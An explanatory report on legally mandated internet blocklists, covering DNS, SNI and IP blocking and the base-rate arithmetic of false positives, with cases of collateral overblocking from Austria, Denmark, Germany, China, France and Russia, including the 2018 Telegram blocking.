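# Legally mandated algorithmic blocklists and how their errors spread through infrastructure

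## How a mandated blocklist works and how one wrong entry reaches many users

A legally mandated blocklist is a list of forbidden items, or a rule that generates such a list, that the law requires private operators to enforce. Internet providers block the websites on it, platforms refuse uploads that match it, and banks hold payments to the people and companies it names. Both democracies and authoritarian states use such lists. Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites from its own servers, cites a Freedom House survey in *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) in which 40 of 70 countries, including the United Kingdom and Germany, blocked websites in some way.

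Operators enforce these lists automatically, so a new entry, even a mistaken one, takes effect for all of an operator's customers at once. A false positive is a lawful item that the system classifies as forbidden. Overblocking is the broader term for blocking anything the law was not meant to forbid. It includes collateral damage, in which an item is blocked only because it shares an address, a server or a rule with the target.

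### From a complaint to a dead connection

A decision published by RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, traces an ordinary blocklist entry. The rights holder Freibeuter found films on the website cine.to, whose operators had no permission to show them. It sent the internet provider next layer a formal warning with screenshots. On 26 August 2022 the provider blocked its customers from reaching the site under that name. In this case, someone classified an item, the item went onto a list, the list reached an operator, and the operator's equipment acted on it. The enforcement point is the place where the list takes effect, here a server that looks up website names.

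*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), written for the research arm of the internet's standards community, divides censorship into prescription (deciding what kinds of material to forbid), identification (working out which traffic or files carry it) and interference (stopping them). Blocklist entries include keywords, domain names and the numerical addresses of servers. For images and video, operators use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints from known forbidden files. Some systems also use a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether a new item is forbidden. In that case the model generates the list as traffic arrives, instead of working from one written in advance.

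*Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes how the original purpose of a block is translated into law, then regulation, then an operator's policy, then the design of a filter, and calls each step "a potential source of unintended consequences". The legislator who wants to stop film piracy never sees the router configuration, and the engineer who writes it had no part in weighing piracy against other concerns. Barnes and colleagues advise policymakers to state a policy in a form that does not depend on the enforcing technology. If an order names a website, the operator can look for the least harmful way to block it, but if the order specifies a server's address, the method is already fixed.

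### Names, addresses and the three places to block

When someone opens a website, the browser first sends the site's domain name to a resolver, a server that uses the domain name system (DNS) to find the site's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. The browser then connects to that address. Because one machine can serve many sites, the browser also has to state which one it wants. On a secure connection, it does this in a field called the server name indication (SNI), which is usually unencrypted. An internet provider can block the site at any of these steps.

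A DNS block works at the resolver, which returns an error or the address of a warning page instead of the site's real address. The block covers everything under the domain, so a site with one illegal page loses its lawful pages too. Barnes and colleagues point out that removing a domain from use also takes down its mail and any unrelated services under the same name.

An SNI block cuts the connection when the named site is on the list. To find the name, the equipment has to look inside the traffic using deep packet inspection (DPI), which covers any analysis beyond the address and port number on the outside of a packet. An SNI block can tell apart two sites on the same server, but it takes a lot of computing power, and a careless rule can do a lot of harm. Hall and colleagues give the example of an operator who means to block one host but blocks the entire popular domain above it.

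An IP block is the crudest of the three. The provider's routers discard every packet bound for the address, whichever site the user wanted. Cloudflare compares this with stopping all mail to a skyscraper because of one tenant. IP blocking has suited the web poorly since 1997, when a change to the web's basic protocol made it easy to put unrelated sites on one server, which is called shared hosting. Content delivery networks (CDNs) such as Cloudflare go much further and serve huge numbers of customers from a small pool of addresses. Providers still block by address because, in Cloudflare's words, it "takes the least effort" and most network equipment already supports it.

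With a DNS block, the provider can show users a page that explains the block and the reason for it, but with an IP block the connection fails, and most people will conclude that the website is broken.

### Four ways for a block to go wrong

The most familiar error is misclassification. A person or model classifies a lawful item as forbidden, and the rest of the chain then enforces that decision as designed. Correcting the error requires reviewing the item again, so the owner needs to know about the block and have somewhere to complain.

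A rule that is too broad may correctly target a pirate site but also block neighbouring sites. An appeal on the merits does not help those sites, because they were never accused of piracy.

A blocklist entry that was correct when it was made can also become wrong later. Websites often change IP addresses, for example to spread load across servers, but the old address stays blocked. RTR (2024), in its yearly report on net neutrality (the rule that providers must treat all traffic alike), describes how this affects a small site whose address changes. If the hosting company assigns the site an address that some provider has blocked, that provider's customers can't reach it, and the timing is unpredictable.

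The filtering equipment can fail too. Hall and colleagues rank deep packet inspection among the most expensive ways of identifying traffic and warn that it can badly degrade a network's service, so operators normally run it on a copy of the traffic while the original packets continue to their destination. If a device sits directly in the path, a fault in it can slow or stop connections that match no entry on the blocklist, and correcting the list doesn't help. The provider may not be able to switch the device off either if a state agency controls it remotely, as Russia's regulator Roskomnadzor does with the filters known as TSPU.

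### Precision, or how many flags are right

Automation makes wrong classification a matter of arithmetic, because a machine can check every item that passes. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are forbidden. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of all checked items that are forbidden), the catch rate *r* (the share of forbidden items that the system flags) and the false positive rate *f* (the share of lawful items that it flags by mistake):

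precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If a system checks 10 million items a day and 1 in 100,000 is illegal, it checks 100 illegal items and 9,999,900 legal ones. If it catches 90% of the illegal items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones, it makes 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, which means about 111 false flags for every correct one.

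Even if the system found all 100 illegal items, precision would rise only to about 1%. Precision depends much more on the false positive rate, which would have to fall from one in a thousand to about nine in a million before even half the flags were right. The base rate, or the share of items that are illegal, matters just as much. If 1 item in 100 were illegal, the same system would make 90,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, a precision of about 90%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without knowing how rare illegal items are in the traffic the system will check.

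This base-rate problem is most severe where a machine screens everything, as with uploads, messages or payments. When a rights holder picks out pirate sites by hand, the list starts from suspects, so the base rate is high and most entries will probably be correct. Network blocking does most of its damage after classification.

### What else sits at the address

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it doesn't measure their consequences. Measuring those requires counting the lawful services that depend on each blocked resource. That number is one for a single uploaded video, but it might be one or several million for an IP address.

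In September 2022, Cloudflare tried to measure how many domain names share an IP address. Its researchers collected about 255 million names, mainly from the registries of .com, .net, .info and .org, looked each one up from five regions of the world, and recorded the addresses returned. The names resolved to about 16 million addresses, an average of 16 names per address, but they were very unevenly distributed. About 44% of the addresses had a single name in the data, while fewer than 10 addresses accounted for 20% of the names, around 51 million, and a hundred accounted for almost half.

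Those figures suggest that blocking an address tends to affect more websites than the average implies. An address picked at random usually carries few names, but operators start from a website, and websites are concentrated on crowded addresses. A typical name in Cloudflare's data has a one in five chance of being on one of the handful of addresses that carry more than five million names each. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since its own addresses are among those that get blocked, and the count of names overstates the number of real sites, since a registered name may have no working website. Neither point comes close to accounting for such a large gap between quiet and crowded addresses.

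### Austria, August 2022

In late August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses to stop access to 14 websites that copyright holders accused of infringement. According to Cloudflare, this made thousands of unrelated sites inaccessible to users in Austria over two days.

Accounts differ on where the addresses came from. Cloudflare wrote that an Austrian court had ordered the block without telling Cloudflare, and Vumetric's *Cloudflare CDN clients caught in Austrian fight against pirate sites* (2022), a short news item, names the copyright organisation LSG as the party that went to court. According to the regulator, RTR, the providers acted on a formal warning from the rights holder, and promptly lifted the blocks after the rights holder's spokesperson announced that the warning had not covered those addresses. RTR's account is probably more reliable, because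 providers reported their blocks to it. WKO's *Netzsperren* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the Austrian economic chamber, records this reporting. If RTR is right, nobody misjudged the 14 sites, no court approved the 11 addresses, and the error arose somewhere between the list and the routers.

The regulator's decision-making body, the Telekom-Control-Kommission, did rule on a separate IP block from the same month. A different rights holder had asked providers to block an address belonging to DDoS-Guard, another delivery network, to stop a copy of a streaming portal. After taking expert evidence, the commission concluded that no provider, regulator or other outside expert can draw up a full list of the sites behind an address. Services that crawl the web can offer only a partial one, so a provider cannot fully check for collateral damage before blocking. The owners of the affected sites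 may not notice the block, because visitors from every other provider still arrive. In August 2023 the commission held that the IP block was disproportionate and breached the EU's net neutrality regulation, and that DNS blocks were enough to protect rights holders.

The rights holder appealed, and the Austrian court hearing the case referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but the rights holder then withdrew. The Court of Justice closed the case and the Austrian rulings became final (RTR, 2026), leaving the questions unanswered for the rest of the EU. Spain has since taken the opposite approach, and OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measures what Spain's blocks affect during football matches.

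A block can also affect people who are not customers of the operator that imposes it. In 2017 Cogent, a backbone company that carries traffic for other networks, blocked a Cloudflare-owned address under a court order. TorrentFreak's *Cogent’s Broad Pirate Site Block Was ‘Collateral Damage’ of a Court Order* reported that this made The Pirate Bay and dozens of other pirate sites unreachable, although the order had a different target. Many people had assumed that The Pirate Bay was the target, since an accidental block looks the same from outside as a deliberate one.

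### Why operators block too much

Suppose the law fines an operator for letting a forbidden item through and attaches no penalty to blocking a lawful one. The operator has an item in front of it and is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that the item is forbidden, *L* the cost to the operator of wrongly letting it through and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

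*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

With a fine of €50,000 and a cost of €50 for a wrongful block, for example to answer a complaint, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1%. An operator acting in its own interest will therefore block an item that is 99.8% likely to be lawful. If wrongful blocking costs nothing, any suspicion is enough. The operator's choice of threshold also partly determines the classifier's false positive rate, *f*, in the precision formula. The fine pushes the threshold down, which raises *f*.

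Operators have a reason not to block too much, since they want to keep their customers. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this, but observe that a service may still find legal liability far less attractive than excluding some content. The incentive is also weaker for small sites. A provider that cuts off a popular video site will hear about it within minutes, but one that cuts off a dressmaker's shop may never hear, particularly if the shop's customers see only a failed connection and blame the shop. The wrongful blocks that remain will therefore tend to be on small sites.

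Austrian providers were subject to a rule against overblocking, the net neutrality regulation. A provider that received a warning had to decide for itself whether the claim was valid, which RTR calls the "involuntary role of judges". Many in the industry had asked for a procedure that would let a provider get a ruling first, but according to the WKO slides the telecoms act of 2021 left it out, so the regulator could review a block only once it was in place. TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023) describes providers who saw that the addresses belonged to Cloudflare, despaired, and blocked them anyway. Providers faced the rights holder's claim immediately, while the regulator's decision on IP blocks came a year later. Where a provider had already lifted its block, the commission noted a past breach and closed the case.

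## National DNS blocking

In 2006 the Danish internet provider Tele2, under pressure from the music industry, blocked the domain of AllOfMP3, a Russian shop that sold songs without the record labels' permission. By June 2025 Denmark's blocklist held almost 2,800 domains, according to TorrentFreak's *ICANN’s DNS Blocking Report Presents Three Key Recommendations*. DNS blocking is easy to set up and spares unrelated sites that share a server with the target. The Austrian commission treated it as the milder option when it ruled against IP blocking. Errors in DNS blocking come from how resolvers work and from careless handling of the lists, and some affect users in countries that never ordered a block.

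### How a resolver gives a false answer

A phone or laptop sends each lookup to a recursive resolver, which does the searching. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) explains that the internet provider usually runs this resolver and configures it automatically, so most people don't know which one they use. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for the domain's ending, such as .de. Those refer it to the authoritative server, which holds the address the site's owner published. The resolver stores that address and returns it to the user.

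To block a site, the provider sets its resolver to answer requests for the site's domain name with an error or the address of a warning page instead of the authoritative answer. *SAC127*, Aaron's (2026) presentation for the security committee of ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system), describes a third option, sending no reply. Users who get no reply may think the resolver has failed.

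On a secure connection, the browser checks that the server holds a certificate for the name the user typed. The server that hosts the warning page has no such certificate, so the browser shows a security alert before the user sees any explanation. Aaron warns that this teaches people to click past such alerts, including the ones that signal a real attack.

A DNS block takes down a site's lawful pages along with the illegal one because a DNS query contains only a host name. The browser sends the part of the address that identifies a single page to the web server only after the lookup succeeds. Some domains supply files or logins to other services, so blocking one of them can break sites that appear on no list. For example, Italian providers took Google Drive offline across the country when they had to block one of its subdomains, as TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another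 Major Anti-Piracy Blunder* reported.

Caching makes these mistakes last longer. Every DNS answer, including a false one, has a lifetime during which the device that received it can reuse it without another lookup. Suppose a provider wrongly blocks a shop's website, gives the false answer a lifetime of 24 hours and removes the site from the blocklist at noon. A customer whose laptop looked up the site at 11:55 may keep getting the false answer until 11:55 the next day, while a neighbour who first looks it up at 12:01 reaches it at once. Providers can limit this by giving false answers a short lifetime, but they do not control the lifetime of a false answer that comes from someone else's equipment and is stored in their own resolver's cache.

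### Forged answers that leave the country

China's filter, often called the Great Firewall, works mainly by DNS injection. Equipment on the main network routes inspects passing queries and sends a forged reply to any that contain a forbidden name. The forged reply usually arrives before the real one, so the resolver accepts it. The equipment doesn't check where a query came from, so it also answers foreign queries that are only passing through China.

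*The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection* (Sparks, Neo and colleagues, 2012, writing under pseudonyms) gives the example of an American who looks up www.epochtimes.de through an American resolver. The resolver has to ask the .de servers in Germany. If the route to them crosses China, the Chinese firewall injects a false address, which the resolver stores and returns to its users, even though their web traffic to the site might never have crossed China.

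To find out how common this was, Sparks and colleagues first located the injecting equipment. They picked about 14 million addresses around the world, roughly one from each small block of the internet, checked that none of them ran a DNS server, and sent them queries for ten well-known domains. Since nothing at those addresses could answer, any reply had to be a forgery. Queries for six of the ten domains drew forged replies at 388,988 addresses, 99.8% of them in China. The researchers then sent queries that expired after a set number of hops, which showed where on the route the forgeries began. All the injecting routers they found belonged to 39 Chinese networks.

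Sparks and colleagues next tested 43,842 resolvers outside the filtered networks, in 173 countries. They asked each one for invented names, such as a blocked domain followed by a random string and then .de. Because these names don't exist, a normal lookup returns an error, and a reply containing an address means that the query met a filter. At least one forged reply reached 11,579 of the resolvers, or 26%, in 109 countries and regions. The share was 88% in Iran, 79% in South Korea and 24% in the United States. Almost all the damage occurred on the routes to the servers for domain endings, above all .de and South Korea's .kr. Only one resolver received a forged reply on the routes to the root servers, which had been the source of an earlier leak.

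The 26% includes every resolver with at least one test query that crossed a filter. Most lookups by those resolvers' users would still have worked, because they involved no forbidden name or took another route.

The test with invented names worked only because the filter matched text too loosely. It treated www.facebook.com.fu, which has nothing to do with Facebook, as forbidden. The same fault can affect real sites. A pattern that matches any name containing torproject.org, the site of an anonymity network, will also match mentorproject.org.

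Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) tested an average of 411 million domains a day for nine months and found about 311,000 that China's DNS filter blocked. It worked out the patterns behind the blocks and identified 41,000 innocent domains that matched them only by accident. It also found forged records for 77,000 domains in the caches of public resolvers, including those of Google, Cloudflare and OpenDNS. Some forged replies contained addresses belonging to Facebook, Dropbox and Twitter, so a user looking for one site could end up at an unrelated company's server.

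China's DNS filter also consists of several systems with different rules. In *Triplet Censors*, Anonymous, Niaki and Gill (2020) tested the million most popular domains over nine months and distinguished three separate injecting systems. *Measurement of Globally Visible DNS Injection* also reports injection in Iran that researchers could observe from abroad.

Sparks and colleagues thought it naive to expect the censoring networks to stop, though those networks could prevent the leak by filtering only their own customers. They had more hope for DNSSEC, which lets domain operators sign their records so that resolvers can check them. A resolver that checks signatures discards the unsigned forgery and waits for the real answer. The .de and .kr registries already signed their records in 2012, but this protected only users whose resolvers checked signatures.

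### Errors in the list itself

On the morning of 1 March 2012, the Danish police blocklist mistakenly included about 8,000 lawful sites, among them Google and Facebook. Customers of two providers, Siminn Denmark and Tele Greenland, who tried to open these sites saw a police notice about images of child sexual abuse. According to Silicon UK, an employee of the police's high-tech crime centre had put the sites in the wrong folder when moving files between computers. The providers' resolvers fetched the folder's contents automatically, and the block lasted more than three hours.

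The faulty update hit two small providers because they were the first to fetch it that day. Siminn's support staff noticed the error and alerted the police, who stopped the list from reaching the other providers, including the country's largest. EDRi's *Google and Facebook blocked by the Danish child pornography filter* (2012), by a member of a Danish group that had opposed the filter from the start, calls this "sheer luck", which seems fair. Nobody had misjudged a site, and the resolvers worked as designed. The system had no check between the folder and the resolvers, not even a crude one that would have held back an update containing google.com.

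Participation was officially voluntary, but EDRi reports that the government had threatened to legislate if providers refused. The same article describes an earlier test from 2010, in which the German campaign group AK Zensur examined 167 domains blocked in Denmark and Sweden and found abuse images on three, or about 2%. Some of the other 164 may have been correctly listed when the police added them, so the test can't distinguish wrong listings from outdated ones. Two of the three illegal sites had been on the Danish list since 2008 or earlier, and AK Zensur got all three taken down with a few emails to the hosting companies.

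In Germany, the problem was clearly outdated entries. Internet providers and copyright holders had set up a clearing house, the CUII, under a voluntary agreement to block pirate sites. The CUII blacked out the domain names in its published decisions, but in 2024 a 17-year-old student and some friends worked out what the providers were blocking and published the list. According to TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked ‘Pirate’ Sites* (2024), 41 of the 122 blocked domains no longer led to pirated material because they had expired, were up for sale or pointed to something harmless. After the press took up the story, the CUII lifted the blocks on 39 of them.

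A third of the list was wrong under the scheme's own rules, and a teenager discovered the errors. The immediate harm was small, since few people are likely to have wanted to visit an expired domain. But anyone who bought one of the domains for sale would have had a blocked site, with no way to look up the block.

### One directory for a whole country

Danish customers were partly protected because each provider ran its own resolver and updated it on its own schedule. Russian customers lack this protection because a 2019 law requires providers to use a national domain name system, a directory controlled by the regulator, Roskomnadzor. According to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*, Roskomnadzor can substitute addresses, send users to other sites or make a site "non-existent" for everyone who relies on the directory.

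In February 2026 Roskomnadzor removed YouTube and WhatsApp from Russia's national domain name system. *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026) cites a Telegram channel that counted 13 missing domains, including Facebook, Instagram, the BBC and Strelnikov's own employer, the German broadcaster DW. Re: Russia also reports at least 13, quite possibly from the same channel. Until then Roskomnadzor had relied mostly on deep packet inspection, which had already made YouTube very slow. A telecoms expert quoted by Strelnikov guessed that the regulator wanted to free capacity for its campaign against Telegram. People who use a foreign resolver are still subject to the TSPU filters in their provider's network.

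These removals were deliberate, but an accidental one would spread just as far. If an official deleted the wrong name from the directory, every provider would be using the updated copy, and customers' complaints would come too late to protect other customers.

Malaysia briefly tried to get a similar result without building a directory. In September 2024 its communications regulator ordered providers to intercept queries that customers had addressed to public resolvers, such as Google's, and send them to the providers' own resolvers instead. Customers would have had no sign that the answer came from their provider. The authorities withdrew the order within days after a public outcry (Tech Policy Press, *When the Tools of Piracy Enforcement Become Infrastructure Threats*). If the order had stood, an error on the providers' blocklist would also have affected people who had chosen a resolver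 that did not use the list.

### French orders against public resolvers

About 21% of internet users worldwide use a public resolver, according to Aaron, and French broadcasters have gone to court to make these resolvers block pirate sites. Article L.333-10 of the French sports code lets holders of sports rights seek a block from anyone able to help stop serious and repeated piracy. *Vie privée, neutralité, DNS* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the orders applied to internet providers from 2022, that some subscribers switched to other resolvers, and that from 2024 the broadcaster Canal+ sought orders against the resolvers too. OpenDNS left France that year. Google and DNS4EU, an EU-sponsored resolver, comply with the orders.

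On 17 April 2026 the Paris court ordered Cloudflare to block 21 domains that carried pirated Formula 1 races and 16 that carried MotoGP, "by any effective means". Cloudflare runs both the public resolver 1.1.1.1 and a delivery network, and it blocked only the sites that used its delivery network. By Canal+'s count, this covered three domains in each group. Télé Satellite et Numérique's *Cloudflare fait de la résistance à Canal+ en France* reports Cloudflare's defence that such blocks are far more effective than DNS blocks. That is true of sites on Cloudflare's network, which it can refuse to deliver to anyone in France, whichever resolver they use, but these blocks have no effect on the other sites.

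On 17 September three judges refused Canal+'s request for a penalty of €50,000 a day for each site still accessible. Rees (2026), in *Piratage sportif*, was the first to report the ruling, and Van der Sar, in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*, sets out the judges' reasons. The April orders had left the method open, and the judges read EU case law as requiring reasonable measures, not complete success. Canal+ had complained that Cloudflare blocked only 72.6% of the domains, but the judges took this as evidence that Cloudflare was trying. They did not explain how that figure fits with three out of 21. Canal+ can still appeal.

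Five weeks later the same court reached the opposite decision on Quad9, a Swiss non-profit foundation that runs a resolver. The broadcaster beIN Sports had obtained an order in May against sites that showed pirated women's tennis, and the list grew from six domains to 58. Quad9 blocked none of them. It collects no data on its users and would have to guess their location from databases that it considers unreliable. Van der Sar, in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Rejects French Piracy Blocks, Weighs Exit*, recalls that German judges had found Quad9's attempt to limit a block to German users inadequate. In 2023, under threat of penalties, Quad9 blocked the site worldwide, and it later won on appeal.

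The Paris judges had seen no proof that a block limited to France would be costly or impossible. They set a total penalty of €1,000 a day, instead of the €580,000 beIN wanted. Because the order ran only until 14 November, Quad9 expected to owe about €24,000. With some 20 similar cases pending, it announced that it would stop serving France on 24 November, Van der Sar reported in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty*. French users thus lost Quad9's service for all websites because of a dispute over 58 domains.

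Both rulings addressed whether the company had made a reasonable effort. Cloudflare could point to blocks on its delivery network, but Quad9 had no second service where it could show such effort, so it would have had to act on the resolver itself. The Internet Society expects blocking orders to favour large operators in general, because small and non-profit ones may be unable to pay for the staff and systems needed to comply with each country's rules.

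French law still applies to Cloudflare's resolver despite the company's success in September. On 15 July 2026 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld an order from the media regulator Arcom requiring Cloudflare to stop users of its DNS service in France from reaching 19 web addresses with material from Russian media under EU sanctions. Cloudflare had argued that compliance would mean rebuilding its service. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* finds some value in the ruling for enforcing sanctions but questions whether a block at one small resolver in one country achieves much.

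### The case for DNS blocking, and the advice of ICANN's committee

Governments use DNS blocking mostly because the targeted site is abroad, where they often have no legal power over the server or its owner. A local block is the one step they can take without anyone else's cooperation. It is also less drastic than suspending the domain, which would remove the site worldwide.

Rights holders also make a financial argument for blocking. *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that wants Congress to allow such blocks, cites KickassTorrents. US prosecutors accused its owner of distributing over a billion dollars' worth of pirated material, and the site earned an estimated $12.5 million to $22.3 million a year from advertising. By 2016, courts in six countries had ordered providers to block it. To prevent overblocking, the paper proposes that courts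 first establish a site's main purpose, so that a lawful platform with some infringing uploads stays up. This is a sensible guard against misjudging a site, but it would not have prevented the Danish folder error or the leftover German blocks, because those errors arose after the blocking decisions, in some cases long after.

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee published *SAC127*, its report on DNS blocking, in May 2025. The committee asks anyone who orders a block to understand the technology, check that the block will achieve its purpose, have a clear policy with a defined review process, and choose the technique that does the least collateral damage. It also advises that a block should not affect networks or users outside the control of whoever imposes it. The committee takes no position on whether any particular block is right.

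China's injection breaks that last guideline. The French orders put resolvers in a more difficult position, because an operator that can't reliably tell where its users are has to apply the block to too few people, apply it to too many, or leave the country. The committee also recommends that resolvers return a standard error code when they block a name, and one of the codes means "censored". The owner of a wrongly blocked shop could then learn from a customer's failed lookup that a block, not a broken server, was the cause. None of the recommendations would give that owner a right to notice or a hearing.

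### Getting a site off each list

Owners of sites on the Danish police list had to notice the block themselves. The police kept even the number of entries secret, made providers promise not to share the list, and worked without court oversight. On the day of the 2012 error, they would not confirm that Google and Facebook were affected. They later changed the system to require two employees to approve each block, which makes new errors less likely but doesn't help anyone already listed. Danish providers' other lists, for piracy, gambling and sanctioned media, are much easier to challenge. TorrentFreak's *Danish Pirate Site Blocking Updated, Telecoms Group Publishes All Domains* describes how the telecoms industry group publishes the domains along with who ordered the blocking, so an owner can look up the entry and knows where to complain.

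In Germany, the CUII's code made the copyright holder who had requested a block responsible for monitoring the site and reporting when the grounds for the block no longer applied. Copyright holders gain nothing from this, which may be why so many entries stayed on the list. Members of the public could also report a domain, though a blocked site is hard to inspect. The student behind the unofficial list reported one and got no reply. A journalist who asked about the same domain heard that the CUII had lifted the block after "someone" pointed it out.

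French sports orders expire with the season or tournament, so a wrong entry lapses then even if nobody contests it. The Arcom order on sanctioned media lasts until the EU lifts the sanctions. A law that the French parliament adopted in July 2026 allows new domains to be added to a blocklist automatically during a live broadcast, with Arcom reviewing them afterwards. A lawful site added at kick-off may well not be reviewed until after the match.

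In Russia, Roskomnadzor can restore a domain to the national directory. Foreign owners whose domains accidentally match a Chinese blocking pattern have nobody to apply to. They can sign their DNS records, which helps against forged responses that leak out of China if the resolver checks the signatures, or they can change their domain name.

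## Russia's register of banned sites and the 2018 attempt to block Telegram

In late December 2012, readers told Vladimir Kharitonov, who ran a news site about electronic publishing, that their internet providers had blocked it. He found the site's IP address in Russia's new register of banned websites. The Federal Drug Control Service had meant to block another site, a collection of folk tales about cannabis, which the same American company hosted at the same address. Kharitonov lost in the Russian courts and took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court's judgment, *Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), describes how the register worked.

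### One register, thousands of providers

In July 2012 a new section of Russia's Information Act set up a single national register of banned sites under Roskomnadzor. Government agencies could order entries in their own field, such as drugs, without going to court. Roskomnadzor then notified the hosting company, which had to ask the site's owner to remove the material. If nobody removed it within a few days, Roskomnadzor added the site's IP address to the register and every internet provider in the country had to block the site. In his slides *Ограничение доступа в России* ("Restricting access in Russia"), the Russian network specialist Philipp Kulin also lists prosecutors, the consumer protection agency, courts and copyright holders as sources of entries.

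An entry could cover a single page, a whole domain, every domain name matching a pattern, or an IP address or range. Entries for pages and domains also included an IP address, and each of Russia's 3,500 or so providers chose which part of the entry to block by. According to the European Information Society Institute's *Third Party Intervention Submission* (2017), a brief that a Slovak non-profit filed in Kharitonov's case, the head of Roskomnadzor said in June 2017 that 50–55% of providers had no equipment for analysing traffic. Those providers had to block by IP address. Better-equipped providers could not pick out one page on a secure site, because the connection encrypts everything after the site's name, so they blocked the whole site. This is probably why Russian users lost access to Reddit in 2015 over a single thread.

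From 2015 Roskomnadzor checked compliance with a device called Revizor, which sat on the customer's side of a provider's network and tried to open banned sites. If it succeeded, the provider was fined automatically, according to *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Alexei Navalny founded. Kharitonov told the court that a provider broke no law by choosing the cruder method. A provider therefore lost money if it missed a banned site but almost nothing if it blocked a lawful one.

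Revizor looked up the current address of each banned domain, so providers had to do the same, and the addresses in the register were often out of date. They fully matched the live ones in only 49% of cases, by Kulin's count, and more than 2,000 listed domains had lapsed and were available for anyone to register. Whoever controlled a listed domain could point it at someone else's IP address, such as YouTube's, and providers that blocked by address would then cut off YouTube. The European Information Society Institute writes that Roskomnadzor had known about this vulnerability since 2012. Activists were exploiting it by June 2017.

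### The leaked register

The public could search the register only one site at a time. For *Decentralized Control* (2020), a study presented at the NDSS security conference, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues worked with Russian activists to obtain five copies of the register digitally signed by Roskomnadzor. They also had a public archive of daily snapshots going back to November 2012. The archive and the signed copies were more than 99% identical, so the researchers could trust the archive for the years in between.

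The register grew quickly. In its first year it blocked 741 IP addresses, according to the Russian monitoring project Rublacklist. The copy of 24 April 2019 held 324,695 addresses, 132,798 domains and 39 address ranges. About a quarter of the domains no longer responded from anywhere. Of the domains that the researchers could sort by subject, 68% were gambling sites, many of them near-identical copies that operators opened under new names after a block. Almost half of the working domains used Cloudflare's shared addresses.

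To see what providers did with the list, Ramesh and colleagues first discarded every item that did not respond to 13 computers outside Russia, since a dead site looks the same as a blocked one. They then requested the rest from six servers in Russian data centres and 14 home connections provided by volunteers. When a warning page appeared, they sent further requests to find out what had triggered it. If the page still appeared when the computer went straight to the site's correct address, but not when the request left out the site's name, the provider was filtering by name.

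More than 90% of the banned domains failed to open on four of the six servers and nine of the 14 home connections. Even on the most permissive home connection, 49% failed to open. The researchers had doubted that a state could block this much without owning the network, but the results changed their minds.

The blocking methods differed much more than the totals. Some providers showed a warning page, some reset the connection, and others let it time out. More than half of the banned IP addresses were unreachable from four of the six data-centre servers, but from only one home connection. Results varied most for address ranges. One server lost all contact with 31 ranges and one home connection with 27, but no other connection completely lost more than six. Whether a lawful site in a listed range still worked therefore depended largely on the visitor's provider.

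Ramesh and colleagues also noticed that Roskomnadzor rarely stopped adding sites, but on many days removed none. Removals jumped after the press reported a case of collateral damage, which helped well-known sites more than obscure ones.

### Where the 97% estimate comes from

The most quoted figure on Russian overblocking comes from the European Information Society Institute, which took it from Roskomsvoboda, the Russian digital-rights group that runs Rublacklist. On 28 June 2017 Russia was blocking 6,522,629 internet resources. Of these, 6,335,850 (97%) were blocked only because they shared an address with a target, or about 34 for each intended target.

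For an earlier estimate of this kind, the same group counted the sites at each listed address and subtracted the targets. The Moscow Times reported that the 741 addresses blocked in the register's first year affected 83,000 websites, while agencies had listed another 1,392 sites by domain name. If each blocked address held one forbidden site, 82,259 of the 84,392 affected sites, or 97.5%, were not targets.

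This figure measures how many sites the register exposed to blocking, which is more than any one customer lost. Cloudflare repeats it and adds that Russia blocked only by IP address, but the institute's own brief contradicts this by implying that almost half of providers could analyse traffic. Customers of those providers may have kept access to many of the 6.3 million sites. The total was also unstable, as Kharitonov told the court it was 3.9 million in October 2017, less than four months later. The percentage is better evidence of how many sites shared the listed addresses than of what Russians could not open on a given day.

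### April 2018

The messaging app Telegram refused to give its encryption keys to the Russian security services. On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court allowed the authorities to block it, and on 16 April Roskomnadzor told providers to cut off Telegram's own IP addresses. Telegram switched to servers rented from Amazon and Google.

Roskomnadzor followed Telegram by listing whole ranges of addresses. By that evening it had added more than 800,000 Amazon addresses and then a Google range, according to Meduza's *Russia's state censor blocks hundreds of thousands of IP addresses* (2018). A range entry fixes the first digits of an address and covers every combination of the rest. The Google entry fixed 12 of an address's 32 binary digits, leaving 20 free, so one line of the register blocked 2^20, or 1,048,576, addresses. Before that day the whole register had covered about 106,000. The new entries cited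 a decision by the prosecutor general's office that was formally separate from the court's ruling on Telegram.

By 18 April the regulator had blocked about 16 million IP addresses, according to experts cited in *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app* (Vasilyeva and Ebel, 2018). Two days later, a Russian network operator put the total at 18.9 million in *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018* (Juri, 2018) and reported that the regulator had moved on to blocking addresses at Microsoft and at European hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner.

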